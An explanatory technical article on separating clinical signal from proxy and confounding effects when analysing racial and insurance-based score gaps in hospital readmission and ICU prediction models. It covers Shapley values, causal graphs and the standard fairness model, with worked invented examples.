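# Separating clinical signal from proxy effects: causal analysis of group disparities in medical prediction models

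## How a gap between patient groups arises in a medical prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses a patient's data, from a few variables to hundreds, to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease now or suffer some outcome later. Clinicians use these models to diagnose patients, make treatment decisions and allocate resources, as *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes. In the United States, many of these models predict readmission, an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, because the federal government has penalized hospitals with too many readmissions since 2012. Hospitals can score patients at discharge and plan extra follow-up for those at greatest risk.

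A medical prediction model may give one racial group a higher average score than another for several reasons. The group may be more ill, the formula may add points for the group label itself, or a variable such as insurance type may produce the difference even if the label is not an input. These explanations can all be true at once, and they call for different responses, so the hospital has to determine which ones apply. Removing a gap due to illness, for example, would take follow-up away from people who need it.

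*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested three common readmission models on 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. One, the LACE index, adds up points for length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidity (other illnesses) and recent emergency visits. Race is not an input, yet in Maryland the index gave a predicted readmission rate of 18.6% for Black patients and 12.9% for White patients, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. The observed rates were 12.8% and 11.1%, a gap of 1.6 points. Another model, the HOSPITAL score, produced a gap of 2.5 points for the same patients.

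Most of the LACE gap therefore does not correspond to a difference in actual readmissions. The figures fit more than one explanation. Black patients in Maryland had longer stays and more comorbidity than White patients. These differences look clinical, though a long stay can also mean that nobody could arrange care at home. Black patients were also seven years younger on average, which should lower their risk, and 31% of them were on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with limited income, compared with 14% of White patients.

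### Gaps in scores and gaps in accuracy

A gap in average scores is a difference between two groups' average predictions, while a gap in accuracy is a difference in how well the predictions match each group's outcomes. Analysts often confuse the two, partly because "accuracy" has several measures. The false positive rate is the share of patients classified as high-risk among those who did not return to hospital. The false negative rate is the share classified as low-risk among those who did. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, and calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates.

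In both states, Wang and colleagues found higher false positive rates for Black patients and higher false negative rates for White patients. Part of this difference follows from the score gap alone. If a hospital uses one cutoff for everyone, the group with higher scores will have more members above it, including more who would have stayed well. Wang and colleagues conclude that such measures are useful for routine checks but do not show how a disparity arises.

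A gap between groups can also appear on one measure and not on another. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested a score of organ failure on 64,015 admissions to intensive care in Boston. Discrimination was equally good for men and women. In either sex, about 77% of the time, a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived (counting ties as half). But calibration differed, because the score somewhat underpredicted deaths among women and overpredicted them among men.

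Even a very good model will generally not perform equally well for every group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers the best predictor that a given set of inputs allows and works through six ways in which groups can differ. In one, illness follows from the inputs by the same mechanism in every group, but the mix of patients differs. In another, the mix is the same, but some unmeasured cause changes the outcome. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of the six. Patients with a 50% risk are harder to classify correctly than patients with a 2% risk, so even a perfect model makes more errors in a group with more patients at 50% risk. For the same reason, equal performance is weak evidence of fairness. All of this assumes representative data and correctly recorded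 outcomes, which hospitals cannot take for granted.

### The causal vocabulary

If performance measures cannot explain a gap, the analyst has to describe how the data arose. The usual tool is a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) gives the example of an arrow from age to severity of disease and another from severity to survival. An analyst who leaves out an arrow is claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another. Many analyses of disparities start from the standard fairness model, a ready-made graph with four blocks.

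The *protected attribute* is the group label whose influence is in question, such as race, ethnicity or sex. A *proxy* is a variable that is associated with the protected attribute and can bring group differences into a model, even when the attribute itself is not an input. Length of stay may be a proxy in the LACE index. *KAISEN* (2026), a project on auditing clinical risk models, shows the mechanism in simulated patients. The model's inputs exclude all 15 sensitive attributes, but disparity still arises through clinical columns that correlate with group. In one setting, the simulation sets the outcomes first and then inflates the values in those columns for the disadvantaged group. The group's true risk stays the same, but a model that relies on the columns misestimates it.

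A *confounder*, in the textbook sense that Carey and Wu use, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. This definition does not quite fit race, because variables such as age do not affect a person's race. In work on disparities, the term covers any variable that is associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it, and that also affects the outcome. Age is the standard example. The seven-year age difference in Maryland would distort a comparison of Black and White readmission rates even if race had no effect on readmission.

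A *mediator* is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that in turn influences the outcome. *Mediation of Racial and Ethnic Inequities*, a study of late diagnosis of cervical cancer, treats age as a confounder and insurance status as a mediator, because race affects what insurance a woman has, and her insurance affects how early a doctor finds the cancer. Adjusting for age removes a difference that race did not produce, whereas adjusting for insurance removes part of the influence of race itself. An analyst who doesn't notice this may report that a disparity has vanished when the adjustment has only excluded the part that arises through insurance.

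A *collider* is a variable that two other variables both cause. Suppose a hospital admits people who are very ill and also people who have nobody to look after them at home. The two traits may be unrelated in the town as a whole, but they will tend not to occur together among inpatients, because a patient who is only mildly ill was probably admitted for lack of help at home. Conditioning on a collider, here by looking only at inpatients, can create an association that does not exist in the whole population.

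An analyst has to give reasons for treating a variable as a confounder, a mediator or a collider, because neither its values nor any feature importance score, including Shapley values, shows which it is.

### What insurance type records

Insurance type is the hardest common variable to place, at least in the United States. Medicaid is a joint federal and state program. Medicare is federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with certain disabilities. Most other people have private coverage, usually through work. Employer plans covered 53.8% of the population in 2024, according to federal figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Census Bureau*.

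Researchers often use insurance as a proxy for socioeconomic status. *MedEqualizer* (2025), a study of bias in synthetic medical records, does so and notes that socioeconomic status may in turn affect access to care and providers' decisions. Insurance is closely related to income. Cohen and Briones (2026), in *Health Insurance Coverage*, report that among adults aged 18 to 64, private plans covered 90.1% of those with family incomes above four times the poverty line and 26.2% of those below the line. Coverage also differed by race, with about 44% of Black adults and 26% of White adults having public coverage or none. It varied by state as well. In states that had not expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults, 18.1% of adults under 65 had no insurance, compared with 9.0% in states that had. Two people with the same income and the same illness can therefore have different insurance labels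 because they live in different states.

Medicare complicates the picture, because for most members it records age and for the rest it records serious illness. People under 65 typically reach it through federal disability benefits, and then only after a wait of 24 months, with exceptions for kidney failure and for the nerve disease ALS, as KFF's *The Connection Between Social Security Disability Benefits and Health Coverage* explains. Readmission rates show how ill these younger members are. In the national figures for 2020 that Jiang and Hensche (2023) give in *Characteristics Of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions, 2016-2020*, the rates per 100 hospital stays were:

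| Insurance and age | Readmissions per 100 stays |
|---|---|
| Medicare, 21 to 64 | 21.4 |
| Medicaid, 45 to 64 (excluding maternity stays) | 19.7 |
| Medicare, 65 and over | 16.0 |
| Private, 45 to 64 (excluding maternity stays) | 11.0 |

Patients with both Medicare and Medicaid count under Medicare in these figures, so some of the poorest patients are missing from the Medicaid row. The same pattern appears within a single diagnosis. *Socioeconomic disparities in in-hospital mortality and 30-day hospital readmission rates* (Ohashi, Austin and colleagues, 2025) reports that among people under 65 with eating disorders, 8.1% of stays on Medicare were followed by readmission, compared with 4.8% on either Medicaid or private insurance. The Medicare patients were probably sicker to begin with, since their eating disorder or another condition was disabling enough to qualify them for the program,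 so Medicare itself is an unlikely cause of the difference.

Medicare may also affect access to care. Its benefits are the same at every age, but KFF's *Overall satisfaction with Medicare is high* found that members under 65 reported worse access and more worry about cost than older members. Members under 65 also lack the guaranteed right to buy supplemental policies.

Coarse groupings of insurance can mislead badly. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) sorts intensive care patients into a "privileged" class with private insurance or self-payment and an "unprivileged" class with Medicare, Medicaid or other government coverage. Hospital mortality in its data was 15.3% on Medicare, 10.3% on Medicaid and 10.2% on private insurance. The excess deaths in the "unprivileged" class therefore come from Medicare, and so in large part from old age. (That does not show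 Medicaid patients were as healthy as private ones, since the two groups may differ in age as well.)

The order of insurance groups by prediction accuracy can differ from one model to the next. The organ failure score that Ellen and colleagues tested had a discrimination of 0.73 for Medicare patients, 0.82 for Medicaid patients and 0.81 for privately insured patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They attribute the lower Medicare figure to age. *Peeking into a black box*, which examined a different model of hospital deaths, found worse predictions for Medicaid patients than for privately insured patients.

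Insurance can have several roles in a causal graph. It is a mediator when race affects income and employment, which affect coverage, which in turn affects care. It is a consequence of illness when disability qualifies a patient for Medicare. When both are true, it is also a collider, so comparing patients within one insurance type can distort the relation between race and illness. Restricting an analysis to people under 65 removes Medicare's link with old age but leaves its link with disability.

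The labels also shift over time. Fortune (2026) reports estimates that changes to Medicaid could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade, and that about 5 million fewer people would enroll in marketplace plans in 2026 than in 2025 after some subsidies expired. If those who lose coverage are healthier or better off than people who were already uninsured, a model fitted to older records will make inaccurate predictions about them.

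### An invented example

Real records mix all of these things together, so an invented example helps separate them. It has two equal-sized groups, A and B, and everyone is under 65. In group A, 40% are aged 50 to 64 and 20% are on Medicaid or uninsured. In group B, 20% are aged 50 to 64 and 50% are on Medicaid or uninsured. Everyone else has private insurance, so no one is on Medicare. Within each group, age and insurance are independent. The difference in coverage is in the same direction as the real one between Black and White adults, but wider.

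Two formulas complete the invented example. Each word in them stands for 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if it is not, with "older" meaning aged 50 to 64:

Probability of severe illness = 0.1 + 0.2 (older) + 0.2 (Medicaid or uninsured)

Predicted readmission risk = 0.05 + 0.10 (older) + 0.05 (Medicaid or uninsured) + 0.30 (severe illness) + 0.02 (group B)

The model gives a score of 5% to a younger, privately insured patient in group A who is not severely ill, and 52% to an older, uninsured, severely ill patient in group B.

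Because the formulas only add terms, the average for a group comes from putting the group's shares in place of the ones and zeros. The share with severe illness is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.22 in group A, and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.24 in group B. The average predicted risks are then:

Group A: 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.166

Group B: 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.187

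| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 to 64 | 40% | 20% |
| Medicaid or uninsured | 20% | 50% |
| Severely ill | 22% | 24% |
| Average predicted risk | 16.6% | 18.7% |

The gap in average scores is 2.1 percentage points. The formula adds 2 points for group B, but the groups also differ in age, insurance and illness, so the gap cannot be attributed to those 2 points alone.

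The invented numbers also produce different error rates in the two groups even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose the formula gives each patient's true chance of readmission, and the hospital labels anyone above 30% high-risk. All the severely ill patients are then above the threshold (their lowest score is 35%), and all the others are below it (their highest is 22%). Among patients who are not readmitted, 15.1% in group A and 16.6% in group B are labeled high-risk (false positives). Among those who are readmitted, 43.1% in group A and 43.7% in group B are not labeled high-risk (false negatives).

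## Why feature importance cannot reveal confounding

An analyst who finds a gap like the 2.1 points in the invented example will probably look first at *feature importance*, a score for how much a model's output or accuracy depends on each input. The software computes these scores from the model and a table of patients, and neither shows which variables affect which others. This limitation remains even when the scores add up exactly to the gap, as they can in a simple formula.

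### Permutation importance and Shapley values

To compute *permutation importance*, the analyst shuffles one column of the data, such as age, so that each patient gets some other patient's age, and runs the model again. If the predictions change a lot, or accuracy falls a lot, the model depends heavily on age. The analyst then restores the column and shuffles the next one. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, the importance score follows the size of the coefficient once all inputs are on the same scale, as *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) notes. However, shuffling can produce patients who could not exist, such as a healthy 30-year-old on Medicare.

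*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction for one patient. Before the analyst reveals anything about the patient, the best guess is the average prediction. The analyst then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the Shapley value of an input is its average step over all possible orders:

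φ(j) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs without j, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average prediction when the analyst has revealed only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), Shapley values are the only method of dividing up a prediction among its inputs that has all four of these properties. The values for a patient add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. An input that never changes the prediction gets zero. Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal values. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each input's value is the sum of its values in the smaller models.

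In a linear model an input moves the prediction by the same amount in every order, so the formula shrinks to:

φ(j) = coefficient of j × (the patient's value of j − the average value of j)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for inputs that are independent of each other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that it also holds for correlated inputs, provided that the analyst fills in the unrevealed inputs without regard to the revealed ones. Shapley values computed this way are called *marginal*. For *conditional* Shapley values, the analyst instead fills in the unrevealed inputs from patients who resemble this patient on the revealed inputs.

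In the invented example, 30% of patients are older, 35% are on Medicaid or uninsured, 23% are severely ill, half are in group B, and the average predicted risk is 17.65%. For an older, uninsured, severely ill patient in group B, the marginal Shapley values are 0.10 × (1 − 0.30) = 7.0 points for age, 3.25 for insurance, 23.1 for severity and 1.0 for the group label. They add up to 34.35 points, the difference between the patient's score of 52% and the average.

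### The invented gap, input by input

These values are *local*, meaning that each describes one patient. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) describes the usual way to get a *global* score, which is to ignore the signs and average the values over all patients. To explain a gap between groups, the analyst keeps the signs, averages the values within each group and subtracts one average from the other. In a linear model, the result is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature. For age in the invented example, that is 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.40), or −2.0 points.

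| Invented example | Global importance (points) | Contribution to the gap, B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 10.6 | +0.6 |
| Older | 4.2 | −2.0 |
| Medicaid or uninsured | 2.3 | +1.5 |
| Group label | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | | +2.1 |

(Permutation importance, taken as the average size of the change in prediction, gives exactly the same global scores here, because every input is a yes or no and the formula only adds.)

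A feature's global importance is a poor measure of how much it contributes to the gap between the two groups. Severe illness has by far the highest global score but contributes least to the gap, because it is almost equally common in both groups. The group label makes the largest positive contribution but has the lowest global score, so an analyst who looked only at the top of an importance chart would overlook it.

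The contributions in the last column are better, and they do add up to 2.1. But the +0.6 for severity combines opposite effects of insurance and age, because severe illness in the example depends on both. Group B has 30 percentage points more patients on Medicaid or uninsured, which raises its rate of severe illness by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. It has 20 percentage points fewer older patients, which lowers the rate by 4 points. The model adds 0.30 points of risk for each percentage point of severe illness, so severity carries +1.8 points from insurance and −1.2 points from age. Reading the +0.6 as a small, clinically justified part of the gap, due to group B being slightly sicker, misses both effects. If group B were as old as group A, the entry for severity would be +1.8.

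The 1.5 points listed for insurance in the table are therefore only part of its 3.3-point effect on the gap. The other 1.8 points are included under severity, where confounding by age masks most of them.

Splitting the +0.6 requires the formula for severe illness, which is not part of the prediction model. The patient table shows that severe illness and coverage are associated, but the same table and the same four contributions could arise if severe illness led people onto Medicaid rather than the reverse.

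*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that this problem is general. It describes four causal graphs that produce identical data on two inputs: the first input causes the second, the second causes the first, a hidden variable causes both, or each affects the other. The prediction model uses only the second input. Marginal Shapley values give that input all the credit, while ordinary conditional values give the first input some credit. Neither set of values changes with the graph, so an analyst cannot use them to determine which graph is true.

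### Importance scores in intensive care

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) ran into the same difficulty with real records in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. They took 43,005 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. They trained five then-current deep learning models to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data and compared 12 feature importance methods.

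One study tested feature importance methods by replacing the inputs each method ranked highest with an uninformative value, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it lost. Permutation importance and a sampled form of Shapley values did about as well as a random ranking. Intensive care data contain many near-duplicate measurements, so a model may lose little accuracy when one is removed, which could explain some of this result. The best method, ArchDetect, measures how the output changes when one input departs from a fixed baseline. It ranked demographic inputs among the most important, including some that standard severity scores leave out.

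Meng and colleagues then averaged the importance of each demographic input within each group of patients. Age mattered most for patients aged 78 and over, which makes sense because old age strongly predicts death in intensive care. They gave a similar explanation for the insurance input, since Medicare patients are often elderly. The ethnicity input was more important for White patients than for others, but they had no explanation for this. They wrote that it was "difficult to identify the confounders" and left the question to future causal research.

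Insurance and ethnicity received the same kind of importance score. Meng and colleagues could explain the insurance score because they knew who qualifies for Medicare, which they could not have learned from any importance method.

Changing the training data can reveal more than scoring a finished model. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' race from ultrasound videos of the heart. They varied how strongly race was associated with age or sex in the training set, for example by making 80% of the White patients male and 80% of the others female. Discrimination for race ranged from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.85, depending on the imbalance. Changing the racial mix had little effect on how well models identified age or sex. Much of the models' apparent ability to identify race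 could therefore come from recognizing age and sex. Duffy and colleagues could detect this because they had chosen possible confounders in advance and controlled them.

### How an irrelevant input gets a negative score

In the invented gap, importance scores are correct sums that are easy to misread. They can also make an input with no relation to the outcome look protective. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with a simple blood test. A doctor measures a patient's glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The measured value is:

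Glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate at breakfast) + 40 × (1 if diabetic, 0 if not) + noise

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, breakfast averages 60 grams of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no connection to diabetes. Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both raise it.

If the reading is 130, these equations imply a 99% chance of diabetes for a patient who ate 20 grams, about 21% for one who ate 60 grams, and less than 0.1% for one who ate 100 grams. A large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes, so a good model will rightly use the amount eaten.

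The Shapley value of breakfast averages the changes in the estimate when the analyst reveals breakfast before glucose and after it. Revealing breakfast first leaves the estimate at 15%, because breakfast alone is uninformative. If the analyst first reveals a glucose reading of 130, the estimate is about 18%, and revealing a breakfast of 100 grams then lowers it almost to zero. The average change is about −9 percentage points. Across all patients, larger breakfasts get more negative values, so a reader could conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

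A group label could mislead an analyst in the same way. In the KAISEN simulation with inflated clinical values, a model that also had the group label could correct for the inflation by lowering its predictions for members of the disadvantaged group. The label would then have a negative importance, even though belonging to the group is not protective.

Martin and Haufe's repair is to treat the input under study differently from the inputs that serve as its context. They call the result cc-Shapley, for "causal context". It keeps the weights of the Shapley formula but replaces each step with:

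E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Y is the outcome, X is the input under study, E is the average, and do(S) means setting the context inputs S from outside instead of observing them. If a doctor could fix a patient's glucose at 130, the reading would give no information about diabetes. Learning about breakfast would then change nothing either, so breakfast gets a score of zero. When glucose is the input under study and breakfast is the context, setting breakfast has the same effect as observing it, because nothing else in the example affects breakfast. Knowing about breakfast makes the glucose reading more informative, and glucose gets the credit.

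They also simulated patients in whom a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and diabetes and BMI both raise blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values were negative for high BMI, whereas the new ones were positive. But the method requires the analyst to know the causal graph. It also takes a lot of computation, since it needs two fitted models for every combination of an input and a context. The scores also no longer add up to the prediction.

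### The same error in regression tables

Epidemiologists knew a version of this problem before Shapley values became popular in machine learning. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named it after the second table in a medical paper, which often lists a coefficient for every variable in a regression model. The fallacy is to read each coefficient as the effect of its variable.

DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial for a program that draws causal graphs, explains the mistake with three variables. Suppose Z is the only confounder of the effect of X on Y. A regression of Y on X and Z gives the effect of X (if its statistical assumptions hold), but the coefficient of Z need not be the effect of Z. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that every variable in a regression gets the same adjustments. Adjustments that are right for one variable may block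 a mediator or condition on a collider for another.

The invented example shows how far a coefficient can be from an input's whole effect. If the formula gives patients' true risks, a regression of readmission on its four inputs will have coefficients of 30 points for severe illness, 10 for being older and 5 for being on Medicaid or uninsured. The 30 points are the whole effect of severe illness, because the regression adjusts for age and insurance, which confound it. The 5 points are only the part of insurance's effect that does not pass through illness. Being on Medicaid or uninsured also raises the chance of severe illness by 0.2, which adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, so the whole effect is 11 points. The whole effect of age is 16 points. Marginal Shapley values in a linear model are coefficients multiplied by distances from the average, so they have the same limitation.

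*Reflection on modern methods* gives the usual advice to fit a separate model for each effect. Except in very restrictive circumstances, a model of how chemotherapy affects the risk of blood clots does not also show the total effects of its other variables. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says the other coefficients are not worth reporting. But the practice remains common, according to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates the problem with preterm birth in 2,963,888 California births. Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021), in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, raised the same problem about a study of risk factors for death from COVID-19.

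### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Before Martin and Haufe, Heskes and colleagues proposed a version of Shapley values that uses causal knowledge. In their version, revealing an input means setting it from outside and letting the change pass to whatever that input affects. Each Shapley value then splits into a direct part, which comes from the model's use of the input, and an indirect part, which comes through other inputs. Marginal Shapley values contain only the direct part.

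"Causal Shapley Values" (Heskes et al., 2020) compares marginal and causal Shapley values on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted about 6,200 rentals. The marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

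An earlier variant, *asymmetric* Shapley values, uses only those orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives the root cause all the credit for what passes through other inputs. For two patients in the same group in the invented example, one privately insured and the other on Medicaid or uninsured, the Shapley values for insurance differ as follows:

| Version (invented example) | Difference in the value for insurance (points) |
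|---|---|
| Marginal | 5 |
| Causal, all orders | 8 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 11 |

The middle figure is the 5 direct points plus half of the 6 that pass through illness, because insurance comes before severity in only half of the orders. The three figures differ because they follow different rules for sharing credit, and none is an error. Heskes and colleagues say the choice of rule may depend on context. They also warn that asymmetric values are unstable, since adding an arrow of zero strength to the graph can shift all the credit from one input to another.

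Martin and Haufe compared several of these variants on the breakfast example. Do-Shapley values measure only what the inputs cause, so they are zero for both breakfast and glucose, neither of which causes diabetes. This is correct but doesn't help a doctor make a diagnosis. The causal values of Heskes and colleagues still give breakfast a negative score. That score correctly describes the model's output, which a larger breakfast does lower, but it is wrong as a statement about diabetes.

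All of these methods need causal information from outside the data. The method of Heskes and colleagues needs the least, requiring only a partial order of causes and effects and a judgment about whether inputs at the same level affect each other or share a hidden cause. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring confounding itself. For a treatment that doctors did not assign at random, it divides up the bias that remains when an analyst adjusts for some patient characteristics but not others. This can show which measured characteristics matter most for a fair comparison. But the method assumes that adjusting for all the measured characteristics removes all confounding, so it cannot detect a confounder that nobody recorded.

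### What importance scores can do

Chen and colleagues defend ordinary importance scores on the ground that people often want to know about the model and not about the world. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they then reset inputs to their average values, starting with the most important. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal Shapley ranking than when they followed the conditional one. If the question is what the fitted model uses, marginal values answer it well. In the invented example, +2.0 points is exactly what the formula adds for the group B label. (Dropping the label and refitting the model might not remove those points, since other inputs could take over its role.)

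Anderson and Visweswaran's results also suggest that these scores describe the model more than the disease. They trained models to predict urinary tract infections in young children with fever, then retrained them with a constraint that made error rates more similar between Black and non-Black children. The importance rankings changed even though the causes of infection had not. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.96 for logistic regression, 0.82 for a model made of many decision trees, and 0.61 for a neural network. The neural network's correlation was low partly because the constrained version barely worked, finding only about 1% of infections.

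Importance scores can also suggest which inputs to study. Chen and colleagues used real data on 1,000 genes to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Ranking the genes by either kind of Shapley value identified more of the 40 than ranking them at random, and conditional values did better than marginal ones because they spread credit among correlated genes. The test was favorable, though, because the response was an effect of the genes and never a cause, so the breakfast problem could not arise.

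The same spreading of credit can help to find proxies. In a model of five-year mortality among 25,535 survey participants, Chen and colleagues left out BMI but included waist circumference. BMI had a nonzero conditional value, although its marginal value was zero, as it should be for an input the model does not use. A protected attribute left out of a model could also have a nonzero conditional value, although they add that simple correlations can reveal proxies too. The drawback is that credit can go to the wrong input. In one example in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), an unused input gets as much credit as a correlated input that the model uses.

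Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, formalizes comparisons between groups as an audit. A second model predicts each person's group from the Shapley values of the first model's predictions. If it does better than chance, the audit counts this as unequal treatment. This can detect differences that cancel out in the average score, like the −2.0 points for age and +2.0 for the group label in the invented example. But in a linear model each Shapley value is just the input on a different scale, so any input that the model uses and that differs between the groups can lead to a finding of unequal treatment, as age alone would in the invented example.

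## Drawing the causal graph for health records

The +0.6 points for severe illness could be split only because the invented example comes with a formula for illness. A hospital has no such formula for its patients, so its analyst has to start from a causal graph. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) proposed the standard fairness model as a template for people who do not know how all the variables affect one another.

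### From a list of variables to four blocks

The analyst begins by defining the outcome and the moment of prediction. For a readmission model, the outcome is an unplanned return within 30 days and the moment is discharge. To explain a gap in scores between groups, the analyst replaces the outcome with the model's score. Part of the graph is then certain, because nothing affects the score except through the model's inputs. Actual readmissions also depend on unrecorded factors, such as help at home.

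The next step is to date every variable. A follow-up visit after discharge cannot affect a score computed at discharge. Insurance needs a date too, since a hospital may help an uninsured patient enroll in Medicaid during the stay. It is easy to get the order wrong. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) worked with a clinical expert to draw a graph for 299 patients with heart failure. One variable was how long the hospital monitored each patient. The graph treats poor follow-up as a cause of death, but monitoring also ends when a patient dies, so the arrow could equally point the other way.

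The analyst then sorts the variables into the four blocks: protected attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome. Any variable other than the attribute and the outcome is a mediator if group membership could have influenced it.

Dates alone cannot show which variables are confounders and which are consequences of race, because people have their race from birth and almost everything in a health record comes later. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), who studied how errors in oxygen readings affect decisions in intensive care, distinguished pre-admission confounders from measurements taken after admission. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but a chronic disease that began before admission may still be a consequence of how society treats the patient's group.

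Finally, the analyst marks unmeasured common causes with two-headed arrows. In the invented example, the group label is the protected attribute, age is a confounder, insurance and severe illness are mediators, and predicted risk is the outcome. A two-headed arrow joins group and age because group B is younger for reasons outside the data.

### What the four blocks assume

In the standard fairness model, the protected attribute and the confounders can each affect the mediators and the outcome, and the mediators can affect the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that an arrow only allows for an effect, which may be zero. The missing arrows represent the assumptions that the attribute does not affect the confounders and that no unmeasured variable affects more than one of these four parts of the graph. The one exception is that the attribute and the confounders may share hidden causes.

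Hidden causes elsewhere do different amounts of damage:

| Blocks that share a hidden cause | What the analyst can still compute |
|---|---|
| Mediators and outcome | The total effect of the attribute and the spurious effect, but not the split into direct and indirect effects |
| Confounders and outcome, attribute and mediators, or confounders and mediators | None of these effects |
| Attribute and outcome | None of these effects |

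Splitting a block into its separate variables sometimes makes the analysis possible in the first two rows, but not in the last. Unrecorded frailty is an example of the first row, since it can both worsen an illness and bring the patient back to hospital. If the outcome is the model's score and the graph includes every input, frailty can't cause this problem, because the score depends only on those inputs. The attribute and the mediators could still share a hidden cause, as could the confounders and the mediators.

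These assumptions allow the analyst to ignore the arrows inside each block. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that two detailed graphs with the same four blocks give the same direct, indirect and spurious effects. In the invented example, insurance and severe illness together account for 3.3 points of the gap, whichever comes first. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) rely on this result in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* for a tool that computes the effects with little user input.

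The shortcut fails when the hospital cares about one mediator in particular. In a lecture also titled *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Bareinboim and Plecko give the example of a judge who accepts prior offenses, but not juvenile offenses, as a reason for different risk scores. Similarly, a hospital that accepts differences in illness but not in insurance needs to know the order of the mediators. Berarducci and colleagues show that the order doesn't matter if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of each other given the attribute and the confounders. Insurance and illness are not independent in this way in the hospital example or in most hospitals.

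### Variables that could go in either block

Moving a variable from the confounders to the mediators changes how much of the gap counts as an effect of group membership, though the gap itself stays the same. Berarducci and colleagues' examples, which use census data on income, show how large the change can be. In one, education is the confounder and working hours the mediator, and about 16 points of a 19-point gap between men and women are attributed to a direct effect of gender. In the other, the confounders are country of birth and "relationship", and the mediators are hours and occupation. The total effect of gender is only 0.5 points of a 17.4-point gap, and almost all the rest is attributed to "relationship". That variable records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife, so it is hard to see how gender could have no influence on it.

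Insurance is normally a mediator, because race can affect coverage. If an analyst treats it as a confounder in the invented example, its 3.3 points count toward the spurious effect and almost cancel the −3.2 points due to age. The spurious effect is then 0.1 points, the indirect effect is zero, and the direct effect is still 2.0. The analyst would report that nearly the whole gap comes from the group label and that coverage hardly matters, even though coverage contributes 3.3 points and the label contributes 2.0.

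Published studies disagree about whether to treat income and neighborhood deprivation as confounders or mediators. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), a study of intensive care, places socioeconomic status among the confounders because it may be correlated with race or ethnicity without necessarily being caused by it. Plečko and Bareinboim also list zip code as a confounder. *Causal Fairness for Decomposing Racial and Sex Disparities in Treatment Allocation*, which examines care for coronary artery disease, instead counts social determinants of health among the mediators that carry the indirect effect.

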